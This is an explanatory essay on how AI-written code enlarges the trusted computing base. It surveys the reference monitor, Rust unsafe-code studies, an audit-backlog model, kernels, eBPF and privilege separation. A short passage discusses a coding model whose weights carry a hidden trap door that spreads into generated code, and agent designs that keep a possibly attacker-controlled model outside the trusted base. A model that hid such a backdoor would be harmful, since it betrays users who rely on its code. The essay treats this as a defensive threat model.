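# How AI-generated code changes the size of the trusted computing base

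## What a trusted computing base is and why its size matters

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is all the hardware and software whose faults can break the system's security guarantee. On an ordinary laptop, it includes the processor, the core of the operating system and the program that checks passwords. A calculator app is normally outside it, because even if a bug makes the app give wrong sums, the operating system still keeps it away from other users' files. Since the early 1970s, engineers have tried to keep the amount of code inside the base, called trusted code, small, mostly because people have to read it, which is slow.

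AI systems that write software make that practice harder to follow. They can produce code faster than a team of programmers could type it, and some of that code becomes part of the base. How much harm this does depends on how many lines are added, whether anyone can identify them, and whether anyone examines them.

Code is trusted if the system relies on it, whatever the code's quality. It is trustworthy if someone has shown, by review, testing or proof, that it deserves that reliance. A password checker that nobody has ever read is still trusted. Official security evaluation is meant to show that trusted code is trustworthy, but it is expensive. microkerneldude's *Trusted vs trustworthy computer systems* (2008), a blog post by Gernot Heiser of OK Labs, gives an industry estimate of $10,000 per line of code for the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme.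 Heiser thought that even this evaluation gave no guarantee, and preferred to shrink the base. OK Labs' own kernel could be as small as 20,000 lines, which he considered small enough for a mathematical proof. Heiser was selling that kernel, but the argument for a small base doesn't depend on that product. If faults per line stay roughly constant, fewer lines contain fewer faults, and a reviewer with a fixed number of hours can spend more time on each line.

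### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

The small trusted core began as a solution to a military problem. By 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them to write their own programs on it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the Air Force, Anderson (1972) assumed that a malicious user would have a legitimate account and write programs to reach files above their clearance. As a defence, Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that sits between every program and everything it might access. Each time a program tries to read a file or run another program, the monitor checks a list of what that program's user may do, then allows or refuses the attempt.

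Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that implement the monitor. They must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke them, and they must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If the system breaks the second requirement by exempting some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Exempting programs can therefore enlarge the trusted computing base unintentionally.

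This had already happened to the commercial systems of the day. On the Honeywell 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended. So the operating system was the real monitor, and with its supporting software it totaled 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anderson judged this too large to analyze completely, and attackers hired to test the system had already broken in several times.

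How small is small enough? Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equated it with being capable of a proof of correctness. Operating systems of 100,000 instructions or more were virtually impossible to validate: every part of a fully privileged system can reach all of memory, so every part has to be right. Nor could teams of friendly attackers fill the gap. As the first volume of Anderson points out, a team that breaks in has found a flaw, whereas a team that fails leaves the security of the system unknown. (In 1972 no known team had failed.)

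The name "trusted computing base" came later. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, used it for all the access-control mechanisms of an operating system. These included the protection provided by a security kernel, which is the part of an operating system that implements the reference monitor, and services like those of the trusted processes that run outside such a kernel. The US Department of Defense (1985) then used the term in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard known as the Orange Book, which graded systems in four divisions from D up to A.

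At this point the definition stopped requiring the base to be small. The Department of Defense deliberately applied the term to systems too large or complex to meet Anderson's third requirement, and allowed that a base might be "the entire trusted computer system". It warned that the more code a base contained, the harder it would be to have confidence in it. For class B3, near the top, designers had to put significant engineering into minimising the base's complexity and excluding every module that protection did not need. Where designers had added security to an existing system, the base spread over most of that system, evaluators had little evidence except tests, and the system stayed in the lower classes.

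Long before AI wrote any code, Rushby (1984) complained in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* that security kernels tended to be large, complex and unstructured. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) had proposed treating a secure system as a set of separate components, only some of which perform trusted functions. This separation makes each component easier to verify, but it does not by itself shrink the trusted computing base, since a trusted function outside the kernel is still part of that base.

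### Where the boundary runs, and for which guarantee

Current systems set the boundary of the trusted computing base in several ways. Programming languages can use a keyword. The Rust compiler, for example, checks how a program uses memory, except for certain operations that it permits only in regions marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for them. A kernel, whether Linux or the much smaller seL4, relies on the processor, which gives kernel code powers that it denies to ordinary programs. A privileged process runs outside the kernel but has rights that other programs lack, such as permission to read every user's files.

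A trusted computing base is always defined relative to a particular guarantee. The Department of Defense's rule was that a system can be called secure only with respect to some specific policy. Suppose a program that decodes public weather maps contains a block marked with Rust's `unsafe` keyword for speed. A wrong index in that block can corrupt the program's memory, so the block is part of the base for memory safety. But if the kernel confines the program to public data, no fault in the block can reveal a secret, so the block is outside the base for confidentiality.

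The reverse case is more awkward because no keyword marks the code that must be trusted. A programmer can use only safe Rust to write the function that decides which doctor may open which patient's record, and confidentiality still depends on that function.

Designers of AI agents now draw a similar boundary and put the language model outside it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a "small, auditable TCB" that includes a policy engine, a checker for information flows and an append-only log, but no language model. Even if an attacker controls the model completely, privileged actions still have to pass the policy engine. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) has a similar division, but some policy decisions, such as whether a document is sensitive, may depend on a statistical classifier outside the base. The deterministic machinery then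 enforces whatever the classifier decided. By the definition above, such a classifier is part of the base for confidentiality if its mistakes can release a secret.

Even if no model runs in the system, a model may have written the policy engine. Under Anderson's rule for tools that build security code, someone must either certify that the compiler has no trap doors or be able to check its output independently. Anderson's report also called for fully cleared people to write the security functions in a secure environment. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler with a hidden trojan horse that copies itself into every later version of the compiler and appears in no source file.

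*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) extends Thompson's problem to models that write code. A model's weights are opaque, a third party updates them, and a compromise there could spread unnoticed into every program the model generates. Certifying that a model is free of trap doors is hardly realistic, which leaves the other half of Anderson's rule, checking the output. A coding model's output is easier to check than a compiler's because it is source code that people can read. But the paper forgoes this advantage by treating the generated code as a build product and the specification as the only artifact an engineer can audit directly. It proposes keeping the model version fixed and logging every run, which helps to trace a compromise but would not reveal one in the code. If nobody checks the generated code, the model remains part of the trusted computing base.

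### Rare, marked and audited

The usual argument for accepting trusted code that nobody has proved correct is that there is little of it, it is visibly marked, and people audit it at least as fast as it grows. These claims tend to be true together, but any one of them can be false while the others are true.

*Vx* (2026), a paper on a new systems programming language, includes a count of the project's own trusted code in which they diverge. The last column below is simple division.

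| Part of *Vx* | Lines | Unsafe blocks | Blocks per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, in Rust | 152,249 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Standard library, in Vx | 34,437 | 434 | 12.6 |
| Task runtime, in Rust | 8,575 | 308 | 35.9 |

Trusted code is rare in this project's compiler but not in its runtime, which has about 300 times as many unsafe blocks per line. The claim that trusted code is marked has better support. Programmers can have the tools list a program's trusted code, including its calls to C functions, and can make any use of trusted code in a chosen package an error. The claim that trusted code is audited has the least support. None of the runtime's 308 unsafe blocks has a safety comment, the customary note explaining why an operation the compiler cannot check is harmless. A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the code, but it leaves the next reviewer with no explanation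 to check the code against.

The count of unsafe blocks also understates how much of the compiler must be trusted. A compiler with no unsafe blocks can still translate a correct program into faulty machine code, so the whole compiler is part of the trusted computing base for anyone running software written in Vx. The 18 unsafe blocks matter for a narrower guarantee, the compiler's own memory safety.

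### The audit backlog

Of the three claims, the one about auditing is the most exposed to a rise in the sheer volume of code, and a line of arithmetic is enough to see why. Call trusted code that programmers have added but nobody has yet examined the audit backlog. From one month to the next it changes like this:

next backlog = max(0, backlog + n × d − r)

Here n is the number of new lines per month, d is the fraction of them that is trusted, and r is the number of trusted lines reviewers can audit per month. The maximum keeps the backlog from falling below zero, since reviewers cannot audit code before it is written.

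Suppose a team adds 20,000 lines of code a month, 1% of them trusted, and its reviewers can audit 500 trusted lines a month. They can audit all 200 new trusted lines, so no backlog forms. If AI raises the team's output to 500,000 lines a month and nothing else changes, the team adds 5,000 trusted lines a month and the backlog grows by 4,500. After a year, 54,000 trusted lines are unaudited. Measuring only the density of trusted code would not reveal this backlog, because the density stays at 1%.

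Reviewers fall behind once n exceeds r/d, which for this team is 50,000 lines a month. To keep up at 500,000, the team would have to cut the trusted share to 0.1% or audit ten times as fast. Halving the share to 0.5% would still leave another 2,000 lines unexamined each month. Even if the burst lasted only one month and output then dropped back to 20,000 lines, the reviewers would have 300 lines of spare capacity a month and would need 15 months to clear the backlog of 4,500 lines.

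At the rate microkerneldude quoted in 2008, auditing would cost $2 million a month for the original 200 lines and $50 million for 5,000. Hardly anyone pays for evaluation at that level, but the cost would grow in the same proportion at any fixed price per line.

Real values of n are hard to find because headline figures on AI coding give AI's share of the code, not the total. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), AI generated about 50% of new code at Google by early 2026, and the startup investor Y Combinator noted in early 2025 that a quarter of the companies in its winter batch had codebases at least 95% AI-generated. If AI writes half of the code that people would otherwise have written, n doesn't change, and on this model neither does the backlog. Problems arise when the total rises, or when AI uses trusted operations more often than people do, which raises d.

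The model is simplified in that it assumes every trusted line is equally hard to audit and one audit lasts forever. The Department of Defense wanted a new evaluation whenever a change could affect the protection mechanisms, so a realistic n would count rewritten lines as well as new ones. With AI, rewriting code takes less effort, as writing it does.

Its weakest assumption is probably that r is fixed. Machines can both write and examine code, and if r rises in step with n, a backlog need not form. The guarantee then rests partly on the examining machine, so Anderson's question about compilers applies to it too, namely whether someone has certified it or can check its output. A proof checker, the program that accepts or rejects a formal proof, is useful here because it can be small enough for people to read in full.

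## Unsafe blocks in Rust and how much people used them

In the backlog formula, d is the share of new code that is trusted. This share is hard to measure in most languages because nothing in the source text marks trusted code. Rust is an exception, at least for memory safety, because anyone can count the uses of the keyword `unsafe` in a program. Researchers did this several times between 2016 and 2024, when people still wrote most Rust code, so their counts are a baseline for judging what AI has changed. But the keyword marks only part of the code that memory safety depends on.

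### What safe Rust guarantees

Safe Rust is Rust code that does not use the `unsafe` keyword. The Rust Project, which develops the language, makes this guarantee: "No matter what, Safe Rust can't cause Undefined Behavior." Undefined behaviour is behaviour to which the language gives no meaning, so anything may happen. Examples include reading memory that the program has already released and data races, in which two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it.

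The compiler enforces most of this through ownership. Each piece of memory belongs to one variable, and the program frees the memory when that variable goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the memory through either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can write. A program that breaks these rules won't compile. The compiler can't always determine whether an index will fall inside an array, so it adds a check that stops the running program if the index is too large.

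Rules this strict also reject harmless programs. *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a function that splits an array in two and returns write access to both halves. The halves don't overlap, but the compiler doesn't distinguish one element of the array from another, so it treats this as two writers to the same array and rejects the function. Rust's standard library, the basic code that comes with the language, provides this function by using unsafe code inside it. Programs that call C libraries or control hardware also need unsafe code, because the compiler can't check the C code or the hardware's behavior.

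The Rust Project's introductory book lists five operations that the keyword permits:

- dereferencing a raw pointer, which means following a bare memory address whose validity the compiler does not track;
- calling an unsafe function, a category that includes functions written in C;
- reading or changing a mutable static, a global variable that any thread can reach;
- implementing an unsafe trait, which means promising that a type has some property the compiler can't confirm, such as being safe to move between threads;
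- reading a field of a union, a piece of memory that the program can interpret as more than one type.

All the compiler's other checks stay on inside an unsafe block. The Rust Project's *Unsafety*, a page of the language's reference manual, has a slightly longer list. Since the 2024 edition of Rust, programmers must also write `unsafe` where they declare foreign functions. A project that moves to that edition can therefore gain uses of `unsafe` without becoming more dangerous, so comparing counts across years requires caution.

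### Safety contracts and sound wrappers

Each unsafe operation is harmless only under certain conditions, called its safety contract. The standard library function `from_raw_parts`, for example, takes a memory address and a length, and treats the memory at that address as an array of that length. Its documentation requires the memory to hold at least that many valid values. The compiler can't check this, so the programmer has to ensure it.

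The author of an `unsafe` block vouches for the contract, while declaring a function `unsafe` passes that duty to its callers. Programmers customarily explain why a block is safe in a comment next to it that begins with SAFETY. *Item 16*, a chapter of advice on avoiding unsafe code, recommends these comments and notes that Clippy, a tool that looks for questionable Rust code, can warn when one is missing. The compiler ignores comments, so it does not catch a wrong explanation.

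Broken contracts account for a great deal of the known damage. Chen, Lu and colleagues, in *CULPA*, examined 64 memory-safety bugs from 39 security advisories that the Rust community published between 2023 and 2025. In all 64, the code violated a contract that the standard library's documentation states:

| What the code did wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Accessed memory out of bounds | 27 |
| Used uninitialised memory | 26 |
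| Used a misaligned address | 7 |
| Used a null address | 4 |

In one case, a function called `create_ring_buffer` reserved space for a buffer and then used the unsafe function `set_len` to mark the buffer as full without writing anything into it. Callers received whatever was already in that memory. The sample contains only bugs that someone found and published, so it can't show how often programmers break contracts. It does suggest that reviewers can find such bugs by comparing each unsafe call with its documentation.

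The function `create_ring_buffer` is also an unsound wrapper. A wrapper is a safe-looking function or type with unsafe code inside, and it is sound if no safe caller can use it to cause undefined behaviour. A caller could use this one correctly and still get uninitialised memory. Deciding whether a wrapper is sound can be hard even for an expert. The Rust Project warns that its list of undefined behaviours is not exhaustive and that no formal model defines what unsafe code may do. *Pre-RFC*, a draft safety standard that a contributor posted for comment, argues that the definition of soundness gives programmers no usable guidance on which functions to mark unsafe.

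A program may use dozens of sound wrappers, and whether they remain safe in combination is a separate problem. In 2015 Rust developers found a bug, nicknamed Leakpocalypse, that arose from the interaction of several libraries, each of which seemed perfectly safe on its own. Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018), in *RustBelt*, gave the first formal proof that the approach can work. They assigned every type a precise meaning, a logical statement of what a program may rely on when it holds a value of that type. Their proof then has three parts:

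1. Each of the compiler's typing rules is valid under these meanings.
2. Any complete program that respects the meanings runs without undefined behaviour.
3. A given library with unsafe code inside respects the meaning of its own public interface.

The team proved the first two parts once, for all programs, and had a computer check the proofs. The third part has to be repeated for every library that contains unsafe code. They completed it for several important ones, including `Mutex`, a lock that lets threads take turns with shared data, and `Rc`, which lets multiple parts of a program own the same value. If every such library in a program passes, and the rest of the program is safe Rust, then the whole program is free of undefined behaviour. So nobody has to examine each combination of libraries or the safe code that calls them.

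The theorem covers a model language that the team designed, which is smaller than Rust. It leaves out traits and simplifies how threads see each other's writes to memory, and the libraries in the proof are translations into the model. RustBelt therefore justifies the method of auditing wrappers one at a time, without certifying the wrappers that people download. (The work also uncovered a soundness bug in Rust itself that nobody had known about.)

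### Why the module is the unit of audit

RustBelt's third condition applies to a library's whole implementation, including code not marked `unsafe`. The module below shows why. It defines a vector of bytes (a list stored in a buffer) with a private field, `len`, for the number of bytes in use.

```rust
mod bytes {
    pub struct ByteVec {
        buf: Box<[u8]>,
        len: usize, // must never exceed the size of buf
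    }

    impl ByteVec {
        pub fn new(buf: Box<[u8]>) -> Self {
            let len = buf.len();
            ByteVec { buf, len }
        }

        pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> Option<u8> {
            if i >= self.len {
                return None;
            }
            // SAFETY: i < len, and len never exceeds the size of buf.
            Some(unsafe { *self.buf.get_unchecked(i) })
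        }

        pub fn grow(&mut self, extra: usize) {
            self.len += extra;
        }
    }
}
```

`get_unchecked` reads from the buffer without the usual check on the index, which saves a little time. Without `grow`, this module is sound because `new` sets `len` to the size of the buffer, nothing changes `len` afterwards, and `get` rejects any index that isn't below `len`.

Suppose someone adds `grow` and forgets to enlarge the buffer. If the buffer holds 8 bytes, `len` starts at 8, and calling `grow(2)` raises it to 10. A later call to `get(9)` passes the test, since 9 is less than 10, and the unsafe line reads a byte beyond the end of the buffer, whose last valid index is 7. The new line, `self.len += extra`, is safe Rust, and the compiler accepts it without a warning. It makes the previously correct SAFETY comment false, even though nobody edited the comment.

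*The Scope of Unsafe* (Jung, 2016) used a similar vector to correct the common belief, held even by some academic researchers, that only functions containing unsafe code need checking. The belief has lasted. *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* (2024), an article by the Rust Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, lists the separation of unsafe code into its own blocks as a safeguard, because when something goes wrong "it is clear what code has likely caused the issue". In the example above, the bad read happens in the unsafe block, but the mistake a programmer would fix is in `grow`.

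Privacy limits how much code can break the unsafe read. Code outside the module can call `new`, `get` and `grow`, but the compiler rejects any direct write to `len`. A reviewer who has checked that every function in the module keeps `len` within the buffer can ignore the rest of the program. If `len` were public, code anywhere in the program could break the unsafe read. *Working with Unsafe*, a chapter of the Rust Project's guide to writing unsafe code, concludes that privacy at the module boundary is generally the only completely reliable way to limit the effect of an unsafe block.

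The code to audit is therefore the whole module that can break the invariant, which here is that `len` never exceeds the buffer. Adding `grow` made the trusted code longer but left the number of unsafe blocks at one, so a reviewer who opened only changes containing the word `unsafe` would have missed it. An easy improvement is to move the type into its own module. If the type sits in a module of 3,000 lines, any of them could in principle set `len` wrongly, but moving it into a module of 100 lines leaves only those 100 to read for this invariant, again without changing the number of unsafe blocks.

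An unsafe block can also depend on functions it calls in other packages, so auditors sometimes have to check code outside the module. Such calls seem to be uncommon. Astrauskas and colleagues found that 52.1% of ordinary function calls inside unsafe blocks went to the standard library and 25.9% stayed within the same package. Only 7.4% went to other packages, excluding those that only provide access to C libraries.

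### How many packages contained unsafe code

Most of the historical studies count crates, which are Rust packages or libraries, and most crates come from crates.io, the public repository. The earliest count, Ozdemir's *Unsafe in Rust* (2016), looked for crates that declare at least one unsafe block or function. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) also counted unsafe traits, using a snapshot from September 2018. Astrauskas and colleagues did the same with a snapshot from January 2020. The Rust Foundation published figures for May 2024, when some programmers were already using AI assistants.

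| Study | Crates examined | Crates with unsafe code of their own | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdemir, 2016 | 3,638 | 1,048 | 29% |
| Evans and colleagues, 2018 data | 15,097 | about 4,400 | 29.4% |
| Astrauskas and colleagues, 2020 data | 31,867 | 7,507 | 23.6% |
| Rust Foundation, 2024 data | about 127,000 | 24,362 | 19.1% |

(The figure of 4,400 is calculated from the percentage.) The methods differ, so the fall from 29% to 19% is only a rough trend. If the trend is real, the share of crates containing unsafe code fell while their number rose about 23-fold, which means that in the backlog formula d fell but n rose faster. Potential auditors faced far more unsafe code in 2024 than in 2016, even before AI wrote much of it.

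A crate counts as unsafe in these studies whether it has one unsafe block or a thousand. Ozdemir also measured functions and blocks, and found that 4.1% of functions and 6.4% of blocks were unsafe. Evans and colleagues found that more than 90% of crates had fewer than ten unsafe blocks. Astrauskas and colleagues found that unsafe blocks and functions made up at most a tenth of the statements in 92.3% of the crates they examined, and that most unsafe blocks were very short. They still declined to conclude that programmers used unsafe code sparingly, because in about a quarter of the crates with any unsafe statements, those statements made up 20% or more of the total.

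Counting only the unsafe code in a crate itself understates how much a finished program relies on. In the sample studied by Evans and colleagues, the average crate depended on twelve others. They found that 38% of crates had no unsafe code of their own but had some in their dependencies, and only 27% had none in either place. This breakdown puts the share of crates with their own unsafe code at 35%, but the figure elsewhere in the paper is 29.4%, and Evans and colleagues don't explain the difference. A crate can depend on another without using its unsafe parts, so they also traced which functions call which. By that measure, between 45% and 54% of crates contained only functions that never reach unsafe code. The result is a range because the targets of some calls are unknown until the program runs.

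Astrauskas and colleagues objected that this approach treats a function as tainted even when it reaches unsafe code through a well-built wrapper. By RustBelt's logic, they are right that such a caller needs no audit. But the unsafe code inside the wrapper is still part of the finished program's trusted computing base, so someone has to check it. The 38% of crates with unsafe code only in their dependencies rely on other people's checks.

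All of these figures leave out the largest dependency, the standard library. Evans and colleagues treated it as trusted and counted its functions as safe unless they were declared unsafe. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues) reports that the library has about 34,000 functions, of which about 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 have safe interfaces but use unsafe code internally. Together these make up nearly a third of the library's functions, and almost every Rust program uses the library.

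### What people used it for

Astrauskas and colleagues concluded that by far the most common reason for unsafe code was to work with code in other programming languages. Of the 557,380 unsafe functions in their data, 44.6% were declarations of foreign functions, most of them probably in C. The Rust Foundation reported that most uses of `unsafe` were calls into existing code in other languages, and that the crate with the most uses was the one that gives access to Microsoft Windows.

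Evans and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their data, only 22.5% of calls to unsafe functions went to C, and 65% went to other Rust functions. The results probably differ because they counted calls, whereas Astrauskas and colleagues counted declarations. A crate that makes a C library available to Rust may declare thousands of functions, most of which other crates seldom call. Only 5.0% of all crates declared any foreign functions, or about a fifth of the crates that had unsafe code. Foreign code thus accounts for much of the volume, but most crates with unsafe code had some other reason for at least part of it. Those reasons included building data structures that need several pointers to the same item and skipping run-time checks for speed, though functions that skip checks appeared in only 4.3% of crates.

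### Why most crates had none

If unsafe code was rare because it was laborious to write, AI could easily make it more common by reducing that work. The reduction matters less if unsafe code was rare because libraries already contained the unsafe code that programmers needed. People usually offer three explanations for the rarity, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The idea that effort deters programmers from writing unsafe code is mostly conjecture. Astrauskas and colleagues assert that even small pieces of unsafe code take significant mental effort, but none of these studies timed anyone writing it. Evans and colleagues surveyed twenty programmers through Reddit. To gain confidence in their unsafe code, 65% read it very carefully until convinced, and half wrote additional tests. But a quarter said they used unsafe code because the safe alternative was too verbose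 or complicated, so saving effort can also lead programmers to use it.

Older code generators hint at what happens when that effort disappears. Astrauskas and colleagues found that 36.1% of the unsafe functions they studied had bodies written entirely in safe Rust. They inspected the ten crates with the most such functions and found that scripts had generated all ten, to control the hardware of small embedded computers. The scripts often marked functions unsafe without apparent need. This is weak evidence about effort, because crates that control hardware would contain plenty of unsafe code whoever wrote them. But it does show that automation produced unsafe declarations in bulk well before language models did.

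*A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation* (2024) describes the advice that Rust programmers give one another, which is to keep unsafe code minimal, document it well and hide it behind a safe interface. Jung and colleagues wrote that programmers consider it a badge of honour to avoid unsafe code entirely, but they didn't measure this. It is less clear whether these norms reduced the amount of unsafe code. Astrauskas and colleagues suggested that a community clean-up campaign might explain the fall from 29% to 23.6%, but they also suggested that many of the newer crates were applications that had never needed unsafe code. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also found few unsafe functions with explicitly documented contracts, so at least the advice about documentation had limited effect.

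Social pressure did affect Actix, a popular Rust web framework. Evans and colleagues recount that its code contained more than 100 unsound uses of `unsafe`, which the community discovered only after a worried user posted about them online. The developers fixed some of them, but a year later the framework still contained unsafe code of doubtful soundness. Anyone could have searched for these uses at any time, because they were all marked with the keyword.

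Reuse is the best-supported explanation. If a few basic crates contain the unsafe code so that others don't have to, unsafe code should be more common in widely used crates, and it is. Evans and colleagues found it in 52.5% of the most downloaded crates, against 29.4% of all crates. The 38% of crates with unsafe code only in their dependencies fit this pattern, as does the Rust Foundation's finding that 34.35% of crates directly call another crate that uses it. None of this proves that programmers would have written unsafe code themselves if the libraries hadn't existed. Reuse also keeps d low only as long as whoever writes new code, a person or a model, calls the existing library instead of writing another version of it.

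There is weaker evidence that these shared libraries are audited than that people reuse them. The Rust Project says the unsafe code in the standard library has "generally been rigorously manually checked", and this is probably the most closely read Rust code. Even there, Cook and colleagues count more than 74 soundness bugs that developers reported over three years.

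## Kernels and other privileged code

Rust's boundary exists only in the source code, and the `unsafe` keyword leaves no trace in the finished program. By contrast, the processor enforces a kernel's boundary while programs run, and a function's source code doesn't show which side of that boundary the function is on.

### How the processor enforces the boundary

A processor always runs in one of several privilege modes. Intel and AMD chips traditionally have four, called rings, but most operating systems use only two. The kernel runs in ring 0, or kernel mode, and all other programs run in ring 3, or user mode. In user mode the processor blocks instructions that would reconfigure the machine, such as those that change which memory a program can reach. The kernel also keeps a table that records whether user-mode code may access each page, a small block of memory. If a calculator app tries to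 read a page that belongs to the kernel, the processor stops the instruction and hands control to the kernel, which normally ends the app.

Programs still need the kernel to open files or use the network. To open a file, a program puts a request number and some arguments in the processor's registers and executes a special instruction. That instruction switches the processor to kernel mode and, in the same step, jumps to an address that the kernel set when the machine started, so the program can't use it to run its own code in kernel mode. The kernel checks whether the user may open the file, prepares it for reading and returns to user mode.

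Code already in kernel mode faces no such check. In Linux, the driver for a sound card shares its memory with the code that controls access to files. Linux also keeps a record of the user ID behind each running program, and ID 0 is the administrator. If the driver fails to check the length of a request, a malicious program may be able to make it write zeros at an address the attacker chooses. The program can use this to change its own user ID to 0 and gain the administrator's rights, even though the driver has nothing to do with user accounts.

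Kernel code is trusted because of where it runs, so it needs no keyword to mark it. The same list-sorting function is outside the trusted computing base in a calculator and inside it in a kernel driver. Anyone can identify a kernel's trusted code by listing what the build puts into the kernel, but that list includes all the kernel's code and doesn't help a reviewer decide where to start. In the backlog formula, d is already 100% for code that goes into a kernel, so AI can't raise it, but AI can still raise n, the amount of new code.

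### Large and small kernels

Linux is a monolithic kernel, so its drivers, file systems and network code all run in kernel mode. It began with 10,000 lines and had reached 40 million by its 35th anniversary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux was announced by Linus Torvalds 35 years ago today*. In November 2026, the news site Phoronix counted 41,605,120 lines in the source, a figure reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Of these, 31,417,938 were code and the rest were comments or blank.

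No machine runs all of this. A running kernel contains the core, the code for one family of processors and the drivers for the hardware present. Drivers can be enormous, though. The one for AMD's graphics chips has nearly 6.4 million lines, as Wallen reported in *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*, and much of that consists of descriptions of the hardware that AMD generates automatically. (Wallen's total for an earlier version is higher than the November count, so line counts of Linux are best treated as approximate.)

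Almost all of this growth came before AI could write useful kernel code. People had already built a kernel hundreds of times larger than Anderson's limit for validation. Human effort kept trusted code small in some systems, but never in the kernel that runs most of the world's servers.

A microkernel keeps in kernel mode only what can't work elsewhere, mainly the code that divides up memory, shares out processor time and passes messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary processes. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, and a computer-checked proof that the C code meets its specification. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and 9 on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team assumed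 that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct.

Linux has about 3,600 times as much code as seL4 had then. At the rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving all of Linux correct would take nearly 40,000 person-years. This estimate is optimistic, because a larger kernel has more parts that can interfere with one another.

Comparing the two directly makes seL4 look better than it should, because a usable system also needs the drivers and file systems that a microkernel leaves out. Moving them into separate processes limits the damage each can do, but some can still do harm. A file server running in user mode can still give one user's files to another, so it remains part of the trusted computing base for confidentiality. A driver can also make its device write directly to memory, bypassing the processor's checks, unless the system uses separate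 hardware to restrict the device's access.

Even so, the separation seems to help a lot. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) assessed how severe critical Linux vulnerabilities would have been in a system built on a microkernel. They judged that almost all would have been less than critical, and that a design based on a verified microkernel such as seL4 would have eliminated 40% of them completely. These are judgements about systems that nobody built, and Heiser helped to create seL4, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. But it is hard to dispute that a microkernel would reduce the severity of many vulnerabilities, given how many Linux faults are in drivers and other code that it would confine.

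### Admitting code without trusting all of it

Few organisations will replace Linux with a microkernel, but there are ways to run more code in kernel mode without relying on every line of it.

Linux already includes eBPF, a system for loading small programs into a running kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. The programmer compiles the program into a simple instruction set with eleven registers and asks the kernel to load it. Before the program runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier works through the paths the program could take, simulating each instruction. For every register, the verifier tracks whether it holds a number or a pointer, and the range of values the number could have or the piece of memory the pointer leads to.

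Suppose a program takes a byte `i` from a network packet and uses it to look up an entry in a table of 16. A byte can be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer puts the lookup inside the test `if (i < 16)`, the verifier narrows the range to 0–15 on that path and accepts the program. To save time, the verifier stops exploring a path when it reaches a state covered by one it has already found safe. It also rejects the program if it has to simulate more than a million instructions. Like the Rust compiler, it therefore rejects some harmless programs.

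The verifier joins the trusted base, along with the code that translates eBPF programs for the processor and the kernel functions that those programs may call. If the verifier wrongly concludes that `i` is below 16 when it could be 200, it approves a program that reads or writes kernel memory outside the table. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul used such an error in the verifier's calculation of ranges to gain administrator rights on Linux. AI tools have since found other faults in the verifier. By 2024 its main source file had about 20,000 lines, more than twice as many as the C code of the 2009 version of seL4.

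If people trust the eBPF verifier, they can load any number of eBPF programs without adding to the trusted computing base for memory safety. This is attractive when AI writes the programs, since the verifier checks each one. But the verifier doesn't check whether a program does what it was meant to do. A packet filter that lets in the wrong traffic can pass, so the filter still has to be correct if the machine's security depends on it.

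Asterinas, a kernel written in Rust, applies a similar idea to its own code, using a design called a framekernel (Peng, Tian and colleagues, *Asterinas*, 2025). Everything runs in kernel mode and shares memory, as in Linux, but only a core framework may use unsafe Rust. The compiler rejects unsafe Rust in the drivers, file systems and network code outside the framework.

Drivers do dangerous things by nature, and the framework has to give them safe ways to do it. In effect, the framework is a very large sound wrapper. It separates memory that the kernel's safety depends on, such as its stacks and page tables, from buffers that hold only raw bytes. A driver can read and write the raw buffers freely, since nothing it writes there can corrupt a pointer the kernel relies on. The framework also restricts which memory a device can reach.

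Peng and colleagues measured the trusted base for memory safety at 14.0% of the Asterinas code. In the other Rust operating systems they compared, the share was between about 44% and 66%. Asterinas supported more than 210 of Linux's system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel) and ran about as fast as Linux.

If contributors used AI to write a thousand new drivers for Asterinas, the trusted computing base for memory safety would stay the same size as long as the framework already provided what those drivers needed. A framekernel thus limits d in a way that Linux can't. But 14% is still far more than most Rust crates contain, and that figure excludes the safe Rust that confidentiality depends on.

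### Privileged processes

Some programs outside the kernel are nearly as powerful as the kernel. The Linux command `sudo`, which lets permitted users run programs as the administrator, starts with the administrator's rights no matter who runs it. In 2021 the security company Qualys found a memory error in `sudo` that let any local user take over the machine. The error had been there for almost ten years, even though `sudo` is a small program and was well known to be trusted.

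Privilege separation reduces this risk by splitting a program into a large process with few rights and a small one with many. In Google's Chrome browser, for example, the code that interprets web pages is huge and handles untrusted input, so it runs in renderer processes that can't open the user's files. A more privileged process, the broker, opens files for them. When a user uploads a photo, the renderer asks the broker for a file, the broker shows a window where the user picks one, and the renderer receives access to only that file.

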